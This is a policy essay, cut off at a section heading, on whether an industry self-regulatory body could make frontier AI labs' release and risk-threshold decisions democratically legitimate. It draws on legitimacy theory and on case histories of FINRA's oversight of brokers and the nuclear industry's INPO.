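# Can self-regulatory organisations give frontier AI labs' risk decisions democratic legitimacy?

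## What a self-regulatory organisation is and what would make its decisions legitimate

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, largely decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to release and who may use it. The US government intervened twice in mid-2026. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its model Fable 5, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. That summer Google, Demis Hassabis (the head of Google DeepMind) and administration officials all proposed giving a self-regulatory organisation some of the responsibility for these decisions. By September, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, three of the labs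 were planning such a body on their own, without government oversight. Its decisions would affect people who never joined it or voted for its board, so it matters whether those people would have good reason to accept its decisions.

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body, funded and partly governed by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for that industry's firms. "Self" here means the industry collectively. A lab's own safety policy is not self-regulation in this sense, because the lab can drop it. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which abandoned a safety guarantee for new models, arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

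An SRO for frontier AI might take over two kinds of decision. The first is where to set a dangerous-capability threshold, the level of ability, for example in cyberattack or biology, at which a model must meet extra safeguards or stay unreleased. The second is the access decision, which covers whether, when and to whom a lab releases a capable model. Thomas gives a hypothetical case that involves both. A new model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk, so the lab must run further safety tests and submit the results before release. Poor results mean more safeguards or no release. If the lab releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend it and fine the company. Expertise alone will not settle where to set the level on the first test, because a low level keeps useful models from medical researchers and a high one exposes everybody else to more risk.

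### From voluntary club to state regulator

In *Self-Regulation*, Ogus (1997) places self-regulatory arrangements on two scales. The first measures autonomy from government, and runs from rules private to a group to rules that a minister or public authority has approved. The second measures legal force. At the weak end, firms follow standards only if they wish; further along, a firm that breaks a norm risks ostracism; at the strong end, it faces legal sanctions. Three positions on these scales matter most for AI. The middle one is the supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO), whose rules and penalties a government agency (the supervisor) can approve, reject or review.

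| | Voluntary club | Supervised SRO | State regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Firms join and leave as they please | Firms must belong in order to do business | No members; the law applies to every firm in the field |
| Rules | Members agree them among themselves | The SRO drafts them and the supervisor approves or rejects them | Public officials write them under a statute |
| Penalties | Criticism or expulsion | Fines, suspension or a ban from the industry, with the force of law | Fines, loss of a licence, court action |
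| Appeal | Whatever the club chooses to offer | To the SRO's board, then the supervisor, then a court | Within the agency, then to a court |

When Thomas wrote in April 2026, every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates work on risk among its members. The Forum has no statutory authority and no supervisor, and a lab that disagrees with the others can leave. The standard example of a supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates more than 3,000 US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets. A broker that leaves FINRA gives up its business. Rivals that agree among themselves to hold back products may break antitrust law, but a statute that makes membership compulsory can also exempt them.

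Some bodies do not fit neatly into any of the columns. For example, the US nuclear power industry has an SRO that has no supervisor and works alongside a separate state regulator.

If a state regulator replaces a supervised SRO, the industry no longer drafts the rules or sits on the board, but the regulator can still draw on the industry's money and expertise. Thomas, who favours an SRO, concedes that Congress could in theory let an ordinary agency fund itself by charging the industry, pay market salaries and skip the slower rulemaking procedures. But he argues that Congress has never given a direct regulator this combination of powers and has repeatedly given it to SROs. His argument relies on the American legislative record, so it carries less weight in countries whose parliaments have acted differently.

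### Legitimacy by vote, by result and by procedure

A decision has democratic legitimacy when people have reason to accept it because the public or its representatives can trace it, contest it and correct it. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) argues that legitimacy gives people a reason to comply with a policy that hurts their interests, even when they could easily avoid complying. A policy that interferes with life, liberty or property therefore needs much more justification than one that leaves everyone better off. An SRO would need little justification to standardise the form on which labs report accidents. It would need far more for a decision to keep a model from every hospital in a country, or to clear one that turned out to help somebody build a weapon.

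Scharpf separates two sources of legitimacy in modern democracies. Input legitimacy, or "government by the people", comes from people having a say in decisions. For example, residents who object to a new parking charge can vote out the council that introduced it. Output legitimacy, or "government for the people", comes from results that serve the public. Hardly anyone has a say in a central bank's interest rates, but people may still have reason to accept them if the bank keeps prices stable.

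Vivien Schmidt developed the idea of throughput legitimacy, which comes from fair and open procedure. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, list its criteria as accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. A planning inquiry has throughput legitimacy when the inspector hears the objectors, publishes the evidence and holds a supermarket chain to the same rules as a corner shop.

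Scholars disagree on how far one source of legitimacy can make up for a shortage of another. Schmidt and Wood report that other scholars often treat good results as making up for weak participation, and the reverse. They argue that good procedure cannot make up for either bad results or a missing public voice, though bad procedure can discredit good results and public participation alike. Scharpf is stricter than the scholars they describe, and denies that good results could fully make up for weak participation, or the reverse.

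The stricter view seems safer for AI, because a regulator of catastrophic risk would have trouble showing results. Its successes would be disasters that did not happen, and nobody could count them. Schmidt and Wood think procedure is essential in this situation, where voters are far from the decision and its effects are hard to judge in the short term.

Elections inside an SRO do not give its decisions democratic legitimacy either. Scharpf points out that not every collection of people is a *demos*, a political community within which a majority may rightly bind a minority. A dozen AI developers who vote on a threshold may bind one another by contract or statute, but their vote does not show that everyone else who must live with the threshold consents to it.

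An unelected body can be connected to the public through a law that elected representatives can change. Scharpf observes that independent central banks and regulators make real policy choices, but that ordinary legislation sets their purposes and can reverse their decisions or end their independence. A supervised SRO has the same kind of connection with one more step: voters choose a legislature, the legislature empowers an agency, and the agency oversees the SRO. A body that labs set up by private agreement has no such connection. A legislature could still pass a law against it, but would have no existing legal control to build on.

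Legitimacy here means moral standing, which is different from the level of trust a poll would measure. An institution can have either without the other. Scharpf describes how Europeans for decades put up with European institutions that looked little like their national democracies, perhaps, he thinks, because those institutions rarely touched anything people cared strongly about. Once the institutions moved into matters such as employment and security, where national interests diverged, their legitimacy became an open political issue. Low trust does not prove low standing either. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, cite polling that put trust in the US federal government below 20 per cent, yet federal agencies still answered to elected politicians and to courts.

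Thomas cites a poll finding that 80 per cent of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. This shows demand for government rules, but not that those adults would accept rules from a body the labs help to run. Even if they came to trust such a body, their trust would not settle whether the body deserved it.

### Accountability and capture

Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. This condenses a definition from Mark Bovens's 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which he developed because he thought the word had come to mean almost anything good. In his definition, an actor must inform a forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. It can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences such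 as a fine, a ruined reputation or a veto over its decision. The consequences need only be possible, but without that possibility Bovens thinks the actor is merely supplying information.

Neither transparency nor consultation is enough for accountability in this sense, though both often pass for it. A lab that publishes a long safety report is transparent but has not yet answered to anyone, because no particular forum has to examine the report. Consultation gathers opinions to inform a decision before it is made, whereas accountability comes afterwards. An SRO could hold public hearings on every draft rule and still not owe anyone an explanation when a rule failed.

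It also matters which forum an SRO answers to, because its members, its supervisor and the courts will want different things from it. Peirce (2015), in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, argues that FINRA answers neither to the industry, as a true self-regulator would, nor to the public or Congress. Robert Cook (2017), in *Why do we need self-regulatory organizations?*, speaking as FINRA's chief executive, pointed to the SEC's powers to amend FINRA's rules, hear appeals from its rulings and remove its officers. Those powers plainly make the SEC a forum in Bovens's terms, but they do less to answer Peirce's complaint, because the public still depends on how closely the SEC chooses to scrutinise FINRA.

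A regulator is captured when it is steered towards the interests of those it regulates and away from the public's. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would lean further towards the railroads as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

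Carpenter and Moss set a higher standard for claims of capture. They say anyone alleging it should give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from that interest towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause much of it. Showing that a rule suits the industry is not enough. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation or is served so badly that it must be replaced, from weak capture, where special interests reduce the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. The economist George Stigler had treated capture as close to inevitable, and many of his followers concluded that governments should deregulate. If capture is usually weak, as Carpenter and Moss suspect, repairing regulation makes more sense than removing it.

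The hardest part of their test is identifying the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested inferring it from statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. Capture is then a departure from the statute's purpose. An SRO with no statute behind it lacks this baseline, so its critics would have to establish what the public interest is each time.

### The arguments for and against

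The argument for letting an industry regulate itself starts with what insiders know. Ogus explains that a legislature may spend less on learning about an activity, monitoring it and punishing breaches if it delegates to people who already understand the trade. Outsiders are at a large disadvantage in AI, where much of what a regulator would need to know is either a trade secret or the know-how of a lab's staff. Insiders can also set higher standards than the law. Cook gives the example of FINRA's requirement of "just and equitable principles of trade", which covers conduct that is shabby but not fraudulent.

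An SRO can also change its rules much faster than a legislature can pass a statute. Thomas notes that minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect on publication, after which the SEC has 60 days to reverse them, and that a full revision often takes a few months. Because the industry pays for its work, the SRO does not have to wait for a legislature to approve funding or limit itself to civil-service salaries. Thomas puts the going rate for AI engineers at roughly $1 million a year.

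Peer pressure is another argument for self-regulation. When customers cannot judge quality for themselves, one careless firm damages the reputation of all, and Ogus describes how this gives the group a motive to police its members. Common rules also help a firm that would like to be careful but fears falling behind its rivals. This is the strongest argument in the AI case, since a lab that delays a model for more testing is at a disadvantage unless its competitors must do the same.

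But SROs have a conflict of interest that even their supporters admit. The SEC's 2004 *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation*, a paper inviting public comment, called the conflict inherent because the same organisation serves its members commercially and regulates them. Unchecked, the conflict can produce fewer rules, badly aimed rules and timid enforcement. The danger grows when an SRO depends heavily on a few members. On the NSX, a small exchange, a single firm accounted for about 47 per cent of transaction charges in 2003. The SEC nonetheless judged that the system had on the whole worked well. An AI SRO with perhaps a dozen members, several of them among the richest companies in the world, would start in the position that worried the SEC. Thomas accepts that a small membership concentrates power, but answers that a supervisor can watch a dozen firms far more closely than 3,000.

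Critics also object that an unelected SRO may write the rules, interpret them, judge alleged breaches and impose penalties, a combination of powers that constitutions usually forbid. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay's remark that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset", since an industry doesn't need to lobby a regulator it already runs. Informal procedures let an SRO act quickly, but they can also leave out the hearings and published reasons that throughput legitimacy requires.

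The last objection concerns people who have no part in making the rules. Ogus reports that lawyers find self-regulation least tolerable when its rules affect third parties, and that economists have long suspected incumbents of using "quality" standards to keep newcomers out. Thomas fairly replies that a newcomer spending billions of dollars on computing to build a frontier model will hardly notice the cost of compliance. But this doesn't apply to developers who want to publish cheaper models openly, and it doesn't address harm to third parties. The reputational motive works because customers can take their business elsewhere, but someone harmed by a pathogen that a stranger designed with a model's help may never have been a customer of any lab. Peer pressure gives the industry a reason to avoid scandals that would reduce sales or bring in the government. To protect everyone else, either the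 public must have a say in the rules or an outside body must be able to overturn them.

How much these objections weigh depends on how SROs have behaved in practice. Stockbrokers, nuclear operators, electricity companies, auditors, newspapers and racecourses have all lived under some form of self-regulation, and the same four questions apply to each:

1. Who authorised the body? A legislature can amend or withdraw a mandate it gave. Firms that founded a club can do the same, for reasons of their own.
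2. Who has a voice in it? This covers votes and board seats, and also whether the people a bad decision would hurt can take part.
3. Who can overrule it? A power to overrule counts for little if its holder never uses it or lacks the knowledge to use it well.
4. What happened when a powerful member broke the rules? Small firms are easy to punish, and an SRO that punishes only them may be protecting the members who pay most of its bills.

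## US stockbrokers: FINRA under the Securities and Exchange Commission

### From the Maloney Act to compulsory membership

FINRA, the usual template for an AI regulator, grew out of a gap in the securities laws. When Congress created the SEC in 1934, it left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves under the new agency. But dealers traded many shares outside the exchanges, by telephone in the over-the-counter market, where no exchange could discipline them. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed associations of brokers to register with the SEC and regulate their own members. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), formed the following year and came to regulate nearly the whole industry.

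The law also sets requirements for such an association, which the SEC listed in a 1996 report on the NASD. The association's rules must aim to prevent fraud, promote fair dealing and protect investors and the public interest. They may not fix minimum profits or discriminate unfairly between customers or dealers, and the association must give members it disciplines a fair procedure. Anyone who suspects capture can therefore compare the association's conduct with a statutory baseline, as Carpenter recommends.

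William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". A commentary from the Cato Institute traces how the Maloney Act extended this philosophy to the brokers' associations, and how it later weakened. According to the SEC, before 1975 the agency could do little to a failing SRO except cancel its registration or write rules of its own, so it rarely acted. Cancelling the NASD's registration would have left thousands of dealers without their main regulator. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC milder sanctions it could realistically use, and put more of the SROs' rules and penalties under its review.

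Membership was at first voluntary in name only, because the Maloney Act let NASD members refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. A firm that stayed out paid the same prices as the public. Congress made membership of an SRO a general legal requirement in 1983, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes. By then the NASD also owned and regulated Nasdaq, an electronic market for over-the-counter shares that it had founded in 1971.

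### The missing odd eighths

Nasdaq relied on competing dealers called market makers. Each one quoted a bid, the price at which it would buy a share, and a higher ask, the price at which it would sell. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the inside spread, and most small customers paid it in full. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. With a spread of an eighth, a customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $125; with a spread of a quarter, the loss was $250. The average stock had eleven market makers, so competition should have kept spreads narrow.

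Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 of the most actively traded Nasdaq stocks in 1991. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. If no dealer uses odd eighths, the spread cannot fall below a quarter of a dollar. According to Eisenbeiss (2002), in *Competition, Market Structure, and Market Imperfections*, they compared the Nasdaq stocks with 100 stocks of similar price and size on the New York and American exchanges. Odd eighths made up more than 40 per cent of quotes on the exchanges and less than 16 per cent on Nasdaq. In the 70 stocks, an odd-eighth quote lasted less than two minutes on average, compared with 20 to 35 minutes for an even one. Trading volume, volatility, company size and share price could not explain the pattern.

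The two professors suspected tacit collusion but said they had no conclusive proof. Richard Ketchum, the NASD's chief operating officer, called the study "irresponsible" and "slanderous" in the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (1994). The market reacted within a day or so of the publicity. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that spreads in several of the biggest stocks fell by nearly half, and that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft started quoting prices in odd eighths together.

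The SEC then opened an investigation, and its staff reviewed thousands of hours of traders' recorded phone calls. It found that dealers followed a convention of moving their prices only in quarter-dollar steps when their own bid and ask were 75 cents or more apart. More than 80 per cent of domestic stocks on Nasdaq's main list fitted the pattern. Traders who broke the convention got angry phone calls, and other firms stopped trading with some of them. One trader said he had complied as a junior because "I wanted to be accepted".

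The most telling evidence came from Instinet, a private trading system where dealers could post prices anonymously and out of public view. The same dealers, quoting the same stocks, used odd and even eighths almost equally there. About 85 per cent of their Instinet quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq's public screen. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for dealers to avoid odd eighths only where customers could see their quotes.

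Some economists still doubt that the convention cost investors much. In *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes*, Barclay (1997) studied 472 stocks that left Nasdaq for an exchange and concluded that avoiding odd eighths had kept spreads artificially wide. In *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, Benston (2007) reworked the test with 1,044 stocks. He traced the difference to 21 thinly traded stocks with very wide spreads and found no support for successful collusion. Barclay was a consultant to investors suing the dealers, and the NASD had engaged Benston in 1995 to review the original research. Benston accepts that the tapes caught some traders trying to fix prices, and disputes only how many did so and whether it worked. The case against the NASD doesn't depend on who is right, because a regulator that hears of possible price-fixing has a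 duty to investigate before it knows how much investors lost.

The NASD had heard of the convention by June 1990, when its Trading Committee, made up largely of market makers, discussed it. One member called it an "ethic", and the committee decided that it was an internal matter for a traders' trade association. In 1992 a senior executive sent the NASD's management a memo describing the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure behind them. When *Forbes* reported the intimidating phone calls in 1993, the same executive told colleagues "I believe this to be true". The NASD investigated none of this. At least once, it signed a contract with an outside economist that let it block publication of the research for $1,000.

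The NASD also enforced its rules unevenly. Market makers must honour the prices they display, but between 1991 and 1994 the NASD brought only six formal cases for failing to do so against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the largest brokers. It brought 13 in 1995, after learning of the SEC's concerns. Meanwhile, it put substantial resources into pursuing small firms that used an automated order system the market makers disliked, and its directory listed a telephone number for reporting them. District committees of brokers decided whether to bring cases, judged them, and decided who could join the NASD.

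This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The statute defined the public interest, policy departed from it, and the industry's committee members helped cause the departure. It is less clear whether the market makers intended to sway the regulator or simply saw nothing wrong with how they traded.

The SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the settlement rebuilt much of the organisation:

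- Non-industry members gained a majority on the NASD's board, and the NASD divided its two roles between new subsidiaries, one to regulate brokers and one to run Nasdaq.
- The district committees lost their power to veto cases, and professional hearing officers began to preside over hearings.
- The NASD committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement, including an audit trail that could reconstruct trading order by order.

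Investors also won $925 million in compensation from the dealers in a class action, according to Benston. From January 1997, new SEC rules made dealers display customers' better-priced orders and publish the prices they had been offering only on private systems. Eisenbeiss found that spreads in Microsoft and Cisco narrowed when the rules came in. But Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found evidence that dealers still behaved anticompetitively afterwards and used odd price steps more when they could quote anonymously.

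The SEC, as supervisor, had not noticed either, although an official study in 1963 had described friendly traders coordinating with each other and committees of members setting wide spreads. The SEC had held ample powers over the NASD since 1975. It opened its formal inquiry in the autumn of 1994, after two professors had published evidence of a pattern that anyone with the price data could have found. In its report, the SEC accepted that it shared responsibility for preventing such conduct.

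### FINRA's board and its money

The NASD gradually sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 it merged with the New York Stock Exchange's member regulation arm to form FINRA. Brokers that belonged to both had been subject to two rulebooks and two sets of examiners, and the merger was meant to leave them with one of each. NASD members voted for the merger after being offered $35,000 per firm, and the SEC approved it. Small firms lost influence because the new by-laws gave separate board seats to firms of different sizes.

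FINRA's board now has 22 seats. According to FINRA, eleven belong to public governors, ten to the industry and one to the chief executive. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a broker or an SRO. They hold half the votes, so they cannot outvote the industry if the chief executive sides with it.

Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors: three for large firms, three for small firms and one for mid-size firms. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) lists 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones, or one governor for every 52 large firms and every 949 small ones. For the large-firm seat in 2026, the nominating committee nominated one candidate, Scott Curtis of Raymond James, who already chaired the board. He won and still chairs the board.

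The board appoints the public governors from a list its own nominating committee draws up. The current eleven include two former heads of the SEC division that oversees trading, a former chair of Ontario's securities regulator and retired executives of Morgan Stanley and Piper Sandler. Heather Traeger, general counsel of the Texas teachers' pension fund, comes closest to representing ordinary savers. These people know the business and have no obvious reason to favour one broker over another, which helps the quality and fairness of decisions. But in Scharpf's terms they add little input legitimacy, because the public has no part in choosing them and investors cannot vote them out.

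FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) gives operating revenue of $1.66 billion. Of this, 60 per cent came from regulatory fees on member firms, 23 per cent from charges for services such as exams and registration, and 17 per cent from contract work, much of it for other regulators. Fines made up less than 5 per cent of net revenue, and FINRA can spend them only on purposes its board approves, such as investor education. This limits the temptation to fine firms to balance the budget.

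Dependence on fees may have the opposite effect. In 2025 FINRA's fees took the smallest share of member firms' revenue in 15 years, and its board granted members $150 million in rebates, $100 million of which it announced in March 2026. The DESK's *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* (2026) pointed out the awkward timing. FINRA attributes the surplus to unexpectedly heavy trading and says it aims to break even over time. It also planned to cut 2026 operating expenses by about 10 per cent from the 2025 budget. The rebates show that surplus money goes to member firms, but they do not show that FINRA underspends on enforcement.

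### How FINRA makes a rule and punishes a broker

A new rule usually starts with FINRA's staff, who consult committees of member firms and sometimes publish a draft for comment. Once the board agrees, FINRA files the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments from anyone. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open proceedings to examine it further, and it can extend the whole process to about 240 days. It must approve a rule that is consistent with the securities laws. If it misses the final deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC can also strike out or amend an existing rule through its own public rulemaking.

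A proposed rule can fail without being formally rejected. In March 1994 the NASD filed a plan to give market makers 15 seconds to turn down small orders that, at the time, they had to fill automatically. The SEC had doubts about how customers would fare, and the NASD withdrew the plan in January 1995 without a formal decision. The SEC can also approve a change very quickly. The NASD filed its reorganisation on 10 April 1996, and *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996) approved it on 11 April, before the public had a chance to comment. Although the approval was only temporary, it shows that the SEC's power to consult the public does not guarantee that it will do so before approving a change.

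A disciplinary case can pass through six stages:

1. FINRA examines a firm, either on a regular cycle or because of a complaint or tip. In 2025 it carried out 970 routine examinations and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations for cause.
2. If the staff find a violation, they may settle it with a letter in which the broker accepts a penalty. Otherwise they file a complaint.
3. A hearing panel decides the case. A professional hearing officer presides, usually alongside two panellists from the industry.
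4. Either side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeal body, which has members from inside and outside the industry.
5. The broker can then appeal to the SEC, which may uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty but not increase it.
6. A broker who loses there can go to a federal court of appeals.

In August 2025, for instance, Wilson-Davis, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, appealed a $490,000 fine from the fourth stage to the fifth, according to FINRA's monthly list of cases (FINRA, 2025). One of its executives also appealed a $25,000 fine and a six-month suspension from supervisory roles. Since a 2024 appeals court ruling for Alpine Securities, FINRA has had to let the SEC review a fast-track expulsion, its most serious penalty, before the expulsion takes effect.

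These appeals protect brokers far better than they protect the public. An investor can seek compensation for personal losses in arbitration, which FINRA also runs. But if FINRA decides not to bring a case, or settles one for a small penalty, the investor has no comparable appeal and can only complain to the SEC or a member of Congress. Federal courts have also held that neither investors nor brokers can sue an SRO for damages over its regulatory work. FINRA's procedure therefore guards against excessive punishment more thoroughly than against excessive leniency, which is what critics of self-regulation mostly worry about.

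### Bars, fines and repeat offenders

FINRA can bar people from the industry for life and expel firms. The totals below come from FINRA's *Key Statistics* and, for 2025, its annual report, except the 2025 figure for fines. That figure is a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, reported by ThinkAdvisor (2026), and excludes disgorgement (the surrender of improper profits).

| Year | Fines and disgorgement ($m) | Restitution to customers ($m) | People barred | People suspended | Firms expelled |
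|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 60.7 | 25.2 | 246 | 375 | 2 |
| 2021 | 97.9 | 47.0 | 269 | 386 | 1 |
| 2022 | 64.4 | 26.2 | 227 | 328 | 7 |
| 2023 | 103.2 | 7.5 | 178 | 257 | 5 |
| 2024 | 75.6 | 24.0 | 182 | 354 | 4 |
| 2025 | about 75 (fines only) | 17.1 | 187 | 235 | 1 |

In 2025 FINRA barred about one registered person in 3,400. FINRA's totals cannot show how many people deserved to be barred, so we cannot tell from them whether that is too few.

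The best evidence on that point comes from *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019), which followed everyone on FINRA's public register of brokers and advisers from 2005 to 2015. Misconduct included regulatory penalties, customer complaints that ended in a payment, and dismissals over wrongdoing. About 7 per cent of advisers had at least one such entry, and at some of the largest firms the share passed 15 per cent. Roughly a third of those with a record were repeat offenders, and advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

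About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at a firm that already employed more offenders than most. Misconduct was more common where customers were older or less educated. The register holds the information an investor needs, but many of the investors most at risk do not seem to use it. Some entries will reflect nuisance claims that a firm settled to save legal fees, so the 7 per cent figure may overstate the wrongdoing. The raised risk of reoffending is harder to explain this way, and a regulator that holds the records could act on it.

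FINRA later gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities disputes, had found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. He also quotes Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, who thinks fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay an occasional fine than spend what compliance requires.

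FINRA's largest penalty of 2025 fits Bennett's complaint reasonably well. It fined Robinhood $26 million, less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue the year before. Robinhood's chief legal officer now sits on FINRA's board as an industry governor. The fine shows that FINRA will act against a prominent member, though the sum probably did little harm to the company.

Small firms have long said that FINRA picks on them because they cannot afford to fight back. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026) reported in January that, according to one set of lawyers' figures, actions against small firms had risen by more than 90 per cent since 2020, while those against large firms had fallen by about a third. Small firms may break more rules because they have fewer compliance staff. But the split resembles that of the early 1990s, and FINRA would need to show that the firms'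 conduct explains the difference.

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions in 2025, 22 per cent fewer than it counted in 2024. Part of the fall is due to policy. Under FINRA Forward, a programme launched in 2025, FINRA has been revising rules it considers outdated and expanding informal "rapid remediation", in which a firm corrects a problem early and avoids a formal review. It also offered staff a voluntary buyout and merged its enforcement, supervision and market oversight departments into one. A partner at the law firm said in Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* that FINRA seems to prefer remedy to punishment in less serious cases. This approach may protect customers sooner, but it also leaves outsiders with less of a public record for judging whether FINRA is being sensible or lenient.

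### Madoff, Stanford and the edge of FINRA's authority

Two frauds that collapsed in December 2008 and February 2009 tested FINRA soon after its creation. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, paid existing investors with money from new ones while sending out statements of trades that never happened. Allen Stanford sold some $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua, promising returns the bank could not earn. Both men owned brokerages that FINRA regulated. In 2009 a special committee of FINRA's board, led by the former US comptroller general Charles Bowsher, examined what had gone wrong.

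FINRA had little excuse for hesitating over Stanford. The committee found that between 2003 and 2005 at least five sources had given the organisation credible warnings that the certificates might be fraudulent. Staff held back partly because they were unsure whether a foreign bank's certificates counted as securities, and therefore whether they had jurisdiction. But the people selling the certificates worked for a member firm, which gave FINRA good grounds to examine the sales.

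FINRA's authority in the Madoff case was limited because the fraud ran through his investment advisory business, and FINRA regulates brokers, not advisers. The committee still thought examiners had found facts at the brokerage that they should have questioned further. The SEC had authority over advisers and had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992, but its inspector general found that it had investigated without checking whether the trades took place. The two cases therefore do not show that a government agency would have done better. They show that a regulator responsible for one type of firm can miss a fraud in a related business, and that uncertainty about jurisdiction can give cautious staff a reason to stop investigating.

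### Abolish FINRA or keep it

In September 2025 the Washington Examiner ran a call to abolish FINRA and similar bodies. A year later it quoted a description of them as an "administrative state inside the administrative state", opaque and unaccountable. This criticism is partly right. Freedom-of-information law does not cover FINRA as it does federal agencies, and the president does not appoint its governors. But FINRA publishes its accounts and disciplinary cases, and the SEC reviews its rules and penalties. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, also checks how well the SEC does this. "Unaccountable" is therefore too strong. Peirce's complaint that the public stands at the end of a long chain is more accurate, and oversight through that chain failed in the 1990s because the SEC did not use its powers.

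FINRA's defenders reply that the SEC could never examine so many firms itself. In 1996 the SEC supervised about 8,500 brokerages with more than 62,000 branches. The number of firms has since fallen to roughly 3,200, but the number of people who work for them has risen from about 530,000 to 630,000. FINRA's computers process about 885 billion market events on an average day. Closing FINRA would mean replacing an organisation that spent $1.7 billion in 2025.

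This is a good argument for a large, well-paid staff funded by the industry, but a much weaker one for giving brokers ten seats on the board and a majority on hearing panels. Defenders need the argument from expertise to justify those, and the Nasdaq scandal counts against relying on it alone. The market makers on the Trading Committee understood the pricing convention better than anyone at the SEC, but when they discussed it in 1990, with NASD staff present, they took no action.

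## US nuclear power: peer inspection in confidence after Three Mile Island

### Why the utilities founded INPO

Nuclear operators have had a stronger motive than stockbrokers to confront one another's failings. In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, which told the industry that October to "dramatically change its attitudes toward safety and regulations". The commission wanted a federal regulator to set strict standards and the utilities to set and police higher ones of their own. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for that second task two months later, according to *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011), which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. INPO has no statutory basis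 and no supervisor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, inspects the same plants separately.

For *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews and compiled the industry's safety indicators. The title refers to the risk the utilities shared, that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them and close every reactor in the country. Officials recalled that each utility had behaved like an "independent barony" before 1979. Rees found that the utilities then united, partly against those among them that ran their plants unsafely. Interviews are good evidence of how peer pressure affects the people who feel it, but weaker evidence that it made reactors safer, because the people who know INPO best have often worked for it or helped to build it.

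Rees sorted the accident's lessons into four themes, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists as management involvement, normative systems (roughly, a shared understanding of what each job demands), learning from experience, and professionalism. All four concern people more than machinery, as do most of the questions INPO asks when it visits a plant.

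Utilities could also cooperate more easily than most firms. In 1979 they typically held regional monopolies, so an engineer who inspected another company's plant learned little that could help win its customers. Trout (2025), who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of every frontier lab. That would give the labs a similar reason to police one another, but they compete directly and have far more to lose by letting a rival's engineers in.

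### Inside an evaluation

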